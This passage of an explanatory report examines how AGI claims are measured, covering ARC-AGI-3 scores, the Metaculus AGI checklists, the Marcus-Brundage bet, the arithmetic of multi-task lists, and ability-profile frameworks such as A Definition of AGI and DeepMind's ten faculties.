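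Publishing both scores lets readers choose the one that fits their question and see how much the result depends on the supporting software. It also helps prevent bad comparisons. Constantin describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra's score came from the adapter. With the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement in under two months.

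Astra's lower score of 62.7% is still above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and that estimate is for the easier public games. Astra may therefore have beaten the average participant under both conditions, although only its score with the adapter reached the stricter baseline.

### A saturated test

Other companies soon caught up. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%. The test still separates smaller models, but no longer the leading ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games.

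High scores no longer require a huge commercial model either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% in the public contest rankings. It ran an openly available model on one graphics card for nine hours, with no internet access. The system makes a few moves at a time to test its guesses about a game's rules, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the score to many small design choices rather than any single one.

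ARC Prize said at the launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when Astra saturated it, although it called the result meaningful progress. The games have a narrow format, and each has a definite way to win. Their rules are fixed, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. A new employee also has to work out unwritten rules, but colleagues change their minds and there is no clear signal of success. Aguilera Briones worried that the earlier puzzles measured an aptitude for one type of puzzle. That concern applies to the games as well, though they cover more abilities.

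ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly. Its results page listed no fourth version in late November, though Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already uses the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would need a new kind of score, because a task with no fixed end can't be scored by the number of moves needed to finish it.

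## Checklists that combine several tasks

ARC Prize did not treat a perfect score on its games as proof of AGI, partly because the games are all of one kind. Forecasters and bettors have tried to avoid that weakness by listing different kinds of tasks that a single system has to complete.

Requiring a system to pass several tasks should give stronger evidence that it is general. In the earlier example, 90% of general systems and 30% of non-general ones pass a task, so a pass triples the odds that a system is general. If a list has four such tasks and the results are independent, 66% of general systems would pass all four but only 0.8% of the others, so a full pass multiplies the odds by 81. But about a third of general systems would fail the list, and most of the gain disappears if the same non-general systems tend to pass every task. The tasks should therefore draw on different abilities,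 as holding a conversation and assembling a model kit do, rather than mostly the same ones, as two written exams do.

A forecasting question or bet also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. A question about AGI may stay open for decades, and the person who settles it may never have met its author. Named benchmarks with pass marks become outdated, even though they seem ideal as criteria.

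### The weak question on Metaculus

Metaculus has two well-known questions of this type. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single unified system has to do four things:

- pass, reliably, a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions
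- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The criteria describe all of these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. This is doubtful for the SAT requirement, since three-quarters of the students who take the exam score below the threshold.

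According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick judged in February 2026 that leading models had met several of the clauses, but not the one about the Atari game. That seems right as a judgement of the models' ability, but it is less clear that they have met the clauses as written.

The Loebner Prize reserved its silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. No program won it, and the contest last ran in 2019, so the checklist clause refers to rules that nobody applies any more. GPT-4.5 has since passed a five-minute typed test, though only when told to play a character. Whether that satisfies the clause depends on whether the reader accepts this format or requires longer conversations or more suspicious judges.

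To answer a Winograd question, a system must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because it was too wide", the word "it" means the jug, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", it means the cupboard. Guessing between the two options scores 50% on average, so a system that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would be expected to score 90%. The test was meant to require common sense, but its published sentences have been online for years. The criteria also don't define a "robust" version beyond naming one example and specifying a human score of 90% or more.

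SAT mathematics is no longer hard for AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of far harder problems. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet. Training data drawn from a large part of the web almost certainly includes more than ten of these exams, so on a literal reading the clause may rule out every leading model, however well it does mathematics. To meet the forecasting site's condition, a developer would have to filter out the exams and train the model again.

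### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It was notoriously hard for game-playing programs because points are rare. A program that learns by trial and error has almost nothing to learn from until it has made a long series of correct moves.

A language model may avoid this problem by having read a walkthrough. The investor Joey Krug ran GPT-6 Astra on the game in September 2026. Whether a run of this kind meets the clause depends on more than the number of rooms the model reaches:

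- The model has to work from the picture. A harness that reads the game's memory and supplies the player's coordinates would break the rule about visual inputs.
- "Learn" could mean any route to competent play, or it could exclude a model that has read the solution. The clause caps practice at the game but doesn't mention reading about it.
- The limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours. That wording seems to allow a harness that pauses the game while the model thinks, so the run could take weeks by the clock.
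- The same system has to meet the other three clauses.

The last condition, that the system be "unified", excludes specialist programs joined together. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing Montezuma's Revenge. But a developer could easily satisfy this condition, in a way its author would probably dislike, by training one language model further on SAT problems, pronoun questions and the game. The model would be able to talk about all its tasks but might be no better at anything else.

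### The strong question

Barnett (2020) wrote a harder list later the same year, for *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", whereas the earlier tasks had to be easy for a typical graduate. The knowledge clause may not meet even this looser standard, because it is doubtful that any one person could reach the required average of 90% across 57 subjects, from law to virology.

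| Clause | Pass mark | How far systems have got | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files | The best-known passes are in five-minute typed chats | "Well-designed", in the estimation of Metaculus' administrators |
| Model car | Assembly of a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people | Robots have put together simple furniture, often with help | "Or the equivalent", "appropriate actuators", "satisfactorily" |
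| Knowledge | A 90% mean on MMLU; older wording adds 75% in every subject | Models passed the 90% mean by 2025 | Whether the 75% floor still applies |
| Programming | 90% of interview-level APPS problems solved at the first attempt | Probably within reach of current models | Little in the wording; the difficulty is getting a score |

The car clause is the furthest from being met. A large-scale kit has small parts that go together in a fixed order, and a robot that forces one early on may not detect the mistake until much later. In February 2026, Epoch AI still placed ordinary furniture assembly in its lowest category of progress. The phrase "appropriate actuators" sensibly allows a team to fit hands made for fine work, so the result depends less on general-purpose hardware. But it is unclear whether the team may also build a frame that holds each part in position, which would leave the robot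 much less to do.

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* includes a more precisely defined robot task. The robot must take dishes out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. Two observers would nearly always agree on whether it had succeeded, but they might disagree on whether a model car with one crooked wing mirror is "satisfactory".

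### Mistakes in the answer key

MMLU, the multiple-choice test in the knowledge clause, looks like the most objective item on the list. A separate Metaculus question about it, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (isinlor, 2020), resolved on June 20, 2025, about two months earlier than forecasters had expected.

Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, and others are ambiguous. If a share *e* of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − *e*. Such errors may partly explain why the best scores level off at about 94%. A required mean of 90% is still achievable, but a required minimum in every subject is harder to meet because the errors are spread unevenly. In a subject with 100 questions and 26 wrong answers in the key, a model that answers every question correctly scores 74% and fails the whole checklist.

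The old clause contained 57 separate conditions, and a model could also fail one by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in five subjects and well above 90% in the rest, with 100 questions in each subject. It has about a 9% chance of scoring below 75% in each of the five, and about a 37% chance of doing so in at least one.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, still includes the floor. Metaculus had removed it from its own wording by late February 2026, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records that wording as requiring only the 90% mean. The change removes a faulty condition, but it also means that people who forecast before and after it were answering slightly different questions on the same page.

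### Tests that nobody has a reason to run

The programming clause has a different defect, which is that it relies on an old benchmark that developers have little reason to run. The benchmark, APPS, is a collection of programming problems in three tiers, and "strict accuracy" means that a program counts only if it passes every test case. Anyone with access to a good model could run APPS in an afternoon, but developers now advertise their results on harder coding tests. Metaculus asked separately for the best score on the easiest tier in *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022), with resolution due on December 31, 2025. That question was still unresolved in June 2026.

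The two-hour Turing test takes more resources to run and may also be embarrassing. Its organizer has to find expert judges and human participants, and the developer has to let a model pose as a person. A judge could also identify the model by asking for something its rules forbid and seeing it refuse. One trader on Manifold argued that a fair version would need so many extra precautions that nobody would ever hold it, and proposed dropping the Turing test from definitions of AGI.

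The car is worse still. A robotics company that wants to attract customers will film its robot folding laundry.

Forecasts on these questions therefore combine two guesses, one about when a system will have the abilities and one about when somebody will bother to show it. The strong question has provisions that reduce the second delay. Metaculus can resolve it in any of three ways, whichever comes first:

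1. A system meets all the criteria in a direct demonstration.
2. Its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them.
3. A committee of three, made up of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett chooses, decides by majority vote.

A statement from the developers is the easiest route and the most open to abuse, because a company with money at stake can make one without publishing a single trial. The developers would have to say that the system can meet these four criteria, including the car task; announcing that AGI has arrived would not be enough.

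The committee could settle the question without any demonstration, but its verdict would depend heavily on one person's choice of colleagues. Metaculus uses the date when the successful system was first publicly described, so a committee that met in 2029 could decide that a system first described in 2027 had qualified.

### One success and a good deal of discretion

Barnett's conversation clause requires a system to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is sufficient, as it is for the car clause. As with the household robots, one success is weak evidence of reliability, and the criteria don't require a team to disclose its earlier attempts.

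Metaculus' administrators decide whether the Turing test was well designed, and somebody has to decide whether another kit is "sufficiently similar" to the Ferrari. Forecasters dislike this kind of discretion because they can't predict how a stranger will use it. But rigid wording would be worse over several decades, because a clause without "or the equivalent" could never be met if the Ferrari kit went out of production. A compromise would be to publish a few rulings in advance, such as whether a different car of the same scale counts and whether the team may sort the parts.

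Some people think a system could meet every clause and still not be AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the market's creator will think it absurd to call the successful system AGI, for instance because it cannot develop new capabilities on its own. A handful of traders put the chance at 76%. That figure is mostly a forecast of one person's opinion, but the worry is reasonable, because none of the four clauses requires the system to learn a job, remember what happened last week or notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

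### Forecasts that moved away

In early 2020, the forecast for the weak AGI question was around 2050. It later moved up to January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. When a trader opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the forecast was October 18, 2025, but it then began to move later.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
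| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |

These are median forecasts, and individual forecasts varied widely. In late October 2025, the middle half of forecasts on the strong question ranged from October 2028 to June 2045.

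The forecast date for weak AGI moved more than five months later between July and the end of October 2025, even though AI did not get worse that year. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, and Todd finds that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public mostly underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026.

Part of this happens automatically, because if the chance of a qualifying demonstration is the same every month, the median date stays the same distance ahead and moves a month later with each month that passes without one. The weak forecast followed this pattern almost exactly, with a median about 22 months away in July and 24 months away in late October. Forecasters seem to have been waiting for an event that might come at any time, such as someone deciding to run Montezuma's Revenge under the right conditions. A trader on Manifold gave that game and the "unified system"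 requirement as reasons for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025.

The strong forecast is harder to explain. Its predicted date moved later by three and a half years in eight months, far more than the passage of time can account for, and then moved earlier by about a year. The delay could have come from doubts about the car or the two-hour conversation, or from new forecasters joining, as the total rose from about 1,500 to 1,800. It is also unclear how many forecasters had read the criteria and how many were predicting AGI as they imagined it. By March 15, 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded an estimate of September 2032. This estimate predates Astra, so it does not show how forecasters reacted to the claims of September 2026.

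"Metaculus expects AGI in 2032" means that the median forecaster expects a system to have satisfied these four clauses, or a committee to say that one has, by 2032. The abilities could arrive years earlier, and a system could also satisfy the clauses without being able to do most jobs.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Gary Marcus has been proposing his own lists since 2022. That year, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet based on five tasks, including the film and cook tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa explain that AI had to manage at least three of the five for AGI to count as achieved.

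On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a longer bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that managing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They divide the tasks by the kind of person who can do them:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters and the twist<br>2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text<br>3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions<br>4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
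| Experts | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases<br>6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or a conversation with a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction<br>8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays<br>9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries<br>10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

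Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Task 10 is an odd fit for the third row because it requires more tedious work than brilliance, though few people have the training to do it.

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if AI's chance of success is above 20 ÷ 22, or 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

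The terms address several defects of the Metaculus lists. Judges acceptable to both sides are to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has had a commercial reason to attempt it, but the judges may have to decide whether a system could write a screenplay without having one to assess. Some tailoring to individual tasks is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

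Commenters on Marcus's post found other gaps. One pointed out that the bet doesn't specify repeatability, so a developer could present a single brief that happens to contain no invented cases. The code task does include the word "reliably". Another commenter noted that writing 10,000 lines of code can be routine or extremely difficult, depending on the language and the program.

### Which of the ten tasks AI can do

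The mathematics task has the clearest pass mark, because Marcus and Brundage added one after a mathematician raised concerns. The system has to formalize the proofs in all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, each using only results that existing libraries contain or that take little extra reading to reach. A system that succeeds on each paper 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing. The AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This is far harder than formalizing most papers in the literature, but it is only one proof, and the bet requires a range of them.

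A more capable internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, which is relevant to the task of making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In a survey from December 2024, the month of the bet, the median AI researcher did not expect a result on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, until about 2054. It would be strange to reject the proof as too easy, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so the judges will have to decide whether "scientific discoveries" covers it and whether solving a famous problem shifts a paradigm.

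The best evidence on the video game task is Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3, where it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline. Those games are turn-based, while "almost any new video game" also includes games that run in real time. There seems to be less progress on the film task, since most models do much worse on short videos than on still pictures.

In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the ARC-AGI result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and that he expected many problems with open-ended work in the real world. A few days later, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and Marcus responded by pointing to the ten tasks.

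Some critics reply that this list sets the wrong standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses independent sceptics of moving the goalposts. When the bet appeared, readers had similarly objected that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

A system needs only eight tasks, so it can skip two of the hardest, but this only partly answers the objection. A system that matched ordinary adults and experts on everything in the first two rows would have six points and need two more from the last row. If it got one for formalizing proofs, it would still need a prize-level book, screenplay or discovery. A system that is generally intelligent under a definition based on a well-educated adult could therefore fall short of eight. The tasks work well for a bet about how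 far AI will get by 2027, but a loss for Brundage would not show that AGI had failed to arrive.

### The arithmetic of "all of these"

People tend to judge a list by its typical item. If each of four clauses has an 80% chance of being met by some date, the list sounds likely to be complete by then. When the clauses are independent, the chance is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

The clauses are rarely independent, because one general improvement in AI could bring several within reach together. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same advance, the chance of meeting all of them is 80%. This is the maximum, since the full list can't be more likely than its least likely clause. If the clauses tend to exclude one another, perhaps because developers who pursue one neglect the rest, the chance could be as low as 20%. A forecaster who thinks the clauses are equally likely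 to be fully linked or independent should estimate about 60%.

A checklist is complete only when its last clause is met. If four independent clauses each have an even chance of being met by 2030, the whole list has about a 6% chance. For the list to have an even chance, each clause would need about 84%. In the Metaculus questions, however, the written clauses will probably be met at about the same time, while the model car task depends more on robotics and the Turing test on someone's willingness to hold it. The model car task may therefore determine the date almost alone, so meeting the other three clauses early need not bring the forecast forward.

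Allowing some failures changes the result a great deal. With every task at 80% and independent:

| List | Tasks required | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Either Metaculus question | 4 of 4 | 41% |
| Marcus and Brundage | 8 of 10 | 68% |
| Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk | 3 of 5 | 94% |

Real lists mix easy tasks with hard ones, and an average doesn't show this. Suppose seven of the tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet each have a 90% chance of success, and the book, the screenplay and the discovery each have a 10% chance. The average is 66%, but the chance of at least eight tasks succeeding is 14%.

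In the dishwasher bet, by contrast, Matthew and Tamay bet on slow progress. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, no more than one of the listed events may happen by the end of 2025 if they are to win. If the list had six independent events with a 20% chance each, there would be about a 34% chance that two or more would happen and they would lose, even though each event was unlikely. A list of this form can show that progress is faster than someone expected, but it doesn't require one system to do everything on it.

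Anyone writing a new checklist has to decide how many failures to allow before seeing which tasks are hard for the candidate systems. Requiring every task makes sense if each one is necessary for AGI, but then a faulty answer key or an unavailable model kit can block a verdict indefinitely. Requiring every task also gives the same result, "not yet", to a system that passes three of four tasks and one that passes none.

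## Scores built from a profile of abilities

A profile of abilities gives a system partial credit, unlike a checklist that requires it to pass every task. The profile's designers list the abilities that make up human thinking, such as reasoning, memory and hearing, and score each one separately. They don't have to guess which tasks, such as assembling a model car, only a general system could do.

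### Ten domains from psychology

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on studies of which mental tests the same people do well on. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but not especially good at rotating shapes, the two list tests probably draw on a shared ability. A century of this work has produced a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top. Most major IQ tests now follow this hierarchy.

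*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with more than thirty co-authors in October 2025, adapts the theory for machines. It divides ability into ten domains worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
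| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
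| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In the domain of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction two, understanding what other people know two, and planning and adaptation one each. One question about what other people know describes a shopper who carries a can of mouldy crisps to the till, and asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation point comes from a card-sorting test in which the candidate must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 missed that point and half the points for induction. Current models would probably do better, since GPT-6 Astra has learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

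*A Definition of AGI* awards both science points to a model that is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology, so a model that knows no biology can still get full marks in science.

The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and testers mark the results by hand using the best tests available at the time. This protects it from saturation, which has already happened to the best-known exam that includes pictures. But two testers may give the same model different totals, and a change in scores over time may reflect harder tests as well as better models.

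### What the 57% contains

GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 12 come from visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or sound, so part of the gain came from giving the model new kinds of input. The other 18 points came mainly from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing.

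Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Any colleague could answer the questions in this domain, such as the name of a person they met or the ending of a draft they read the day before. A model can answer them if the conversation is still in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability hides the lack of another, and argues that relying on the context window fails for work that builds up over days or weeks.

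Adam Khoja, a co-author, thinks ordinary research and engineering can close most of the other gaps but that memory needs a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Writing with Hiscott, he gives a 50% chance that a public model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

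No 2026 model appears to have a published score. The *A Definition of AGI* project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the AGI Society noted in September 2026 that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that is several generations behind the current ones. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory once it had suitable supporting software, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Todd also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

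The framework omits movement and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's limbs and sensors, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to make a sandwich. It also omits specialist knowledge of particular jobs, so the score does not predict how much work a system could take over. The example questions are in English and assume a particular culture.

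The phrase "well-educated adult" is misleading too. According to the paper, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not a person with a degree. Few graduates could answer the paper's questions on Iran's Guardian Council, molecular geometry and calculus in one sitting.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework, dated March 2026, centres on a measured human baseline.

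The new framework builds on DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* from 2023, which separated the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. In Todd's summary, a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence beats everyone. A 2025 update still rated the systems of the time as "emerging", below competent. The new framework adds a list of abilities to test, which the levels lacked.

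Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Generation includes motor control, so physical skill counts at least a little. Speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. *A Definition of AGI* instead makes speed a tenth of its score.

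The protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of private tasks that target each faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and have passed an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of those people that the system outperforms.

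This comparison group is easier to beat than the skilled people of the 2023 levels, but the profile can still be hard to match. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people would not manage this. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰). If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would be. A tester who wants to know whether a machine is as versatile as a typical person should therefore count how many faculties typical people score below the median on, and allow the machine the same number.

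The framework tests the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. But these tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. DeepMind responds by considering each test separately and at least giving human test-takers the same tools.

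The profiles published so far show only hypothetical systems. Many of the listed abilities do not yet have good private tests, and the largest gaps are in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind is working with academics to build these tests.

### How to average a profile

If a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%, but the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0%.

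The right choice depends on how real tasks combine the abilities. A system with nine of the ten abilities could do 90% of tasks if each task needed one ability picked at random, 70% if each needed three, and none if each needed all ten.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids settling on one mean by using a whole family of them:

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

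Here *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the domain scores, and *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak scores the most, at *p* = −1. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the three results are 50%, 30% and 18%. The coherence measure is the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

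| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 58% is one point above the current figure in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5's geometric mean needs a larger correction, from 16% to 0%, because its score for memory storage is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks so that the formulas still work. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result. The coherence measure is less sensitive to this choice, and GPT-5 would still score about 22% on it with a true zero.

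The coherence score depends heavily on whether an ability is absent or merely poor. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points to 61%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. A tester's decision about whether a product's saved notes count as memory could therefore change the coherence score greatly.

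Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because puzzle designers can raise or lower scores by changing the difficulty, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Fourati's better argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and a complex machine is often limited by its weakest part. GPT-5's profile counts against a strict version of this argument, because the model got full marks for mathematics and reading but scored zero for memory storage. The weakness may matter more in a job that lasts for weeks, and none of the mathematics or reading questions resembles such a job.

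Strict averaging also gives odd results for people. A deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, though deafness does not make anyone less generally intelligent. The problem gets worse when the same rule applies within each domain. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's auditory score would fall from 60% to about 1%, because the model scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds. A tone-deaf person's score would fall in a similar way.

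*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its total could mislead, since a system with no memory storage could still score 90%, and recommends publishing the profile alongside the total. It also describes its equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. The choice of mean makes no difference at 100%, which requires perfect scores in all ten domains, but it matters for totals just below that. A system could reach the 95% in Khoja's forecast with perfect scores in nine domains and 50% in memory storage, so a tester who accepts a total below 100% should also set a minimum for each domain.

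### A general factor in machines

People's abilities are correlated, so a psychologist can test a few and make a fair guess about the rest. If models' abilities were correlated in the same way, a tester could skip testing much of the profile.

Krakauer found a common factor that explained 90% of the variation in models' scores across five benchmarks, but this partly reflects steady progress from one model to the next. After Krakauer subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date would predict, the factor still explained 77%, so models that are good for their age on one benchmark tend to be good for their age on the others. Krakauer also cites an earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which a common factor explained 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge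 more than an ability to solve new problems.

Krakauer's paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, has weaker evidence for the fall than for the rise. The G factor's share dropped from 92% to 64% when Krakauer compared separate periods. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing sample, the share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%.

Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the common factor. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, while the correlations between the two pairs were mostly negative. This may mean that models specialize in either hard reasoning or fluent execution. But some negative correlation would appear even without specialization. The factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's leftover scores must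 add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation close to −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so the pairings are better evidence of specialization than the negative average is.

Models can have very uneven profiles even when their scores share a strong common factor. Correlations show whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, not whether each model's abilities are at the same level. If every model scored zero for memory storage, that domain would have no variation and could not weaken the factor. The benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis do not test long-term memory, hearing or sight, so the 90% does not justify skipping those parts of the profile.

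### Borrowing a theory of human differences

The human theory has a similar gap because psychologists identified its abilities by studying how people differ, which would not reveal an ability that all adults share equally. Intelligence tests, like bar exams, therefore leave out things that almost anyone can do. A machine might score 100% and still be unable, for example, to distinguish between its manager's instructions and those printed on a leaflet it is filing.

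Burnell and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. A patient who loses one ability after an injury but keeps another shows that the two are separate, even if healthy people rarely differ in either. DeepMind's list has separate entries for attention and metacognition, but neither is among the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*.

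Both frameworks still start from human minds. DeepMind accepts that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop others that don't fit its list. Krakauer would go further and describe each kind of intelligence, animal or artificial, by the set of abilities it covers. That would suit comparisons between species, but a test for AGI has to include what people can do, because AGI means matching people.

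A low score may not mean the same thing in a machine as in a person. A person with a low planning score would struggle to organize a house move, but a machine with the same score might manage by trying thousands of arrangements. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. Researchers could profile twenty systems, give them all the same month of varied office work, and check whether those with low planning scores fail at long projects and those with low social scores mishandle customers.

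## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

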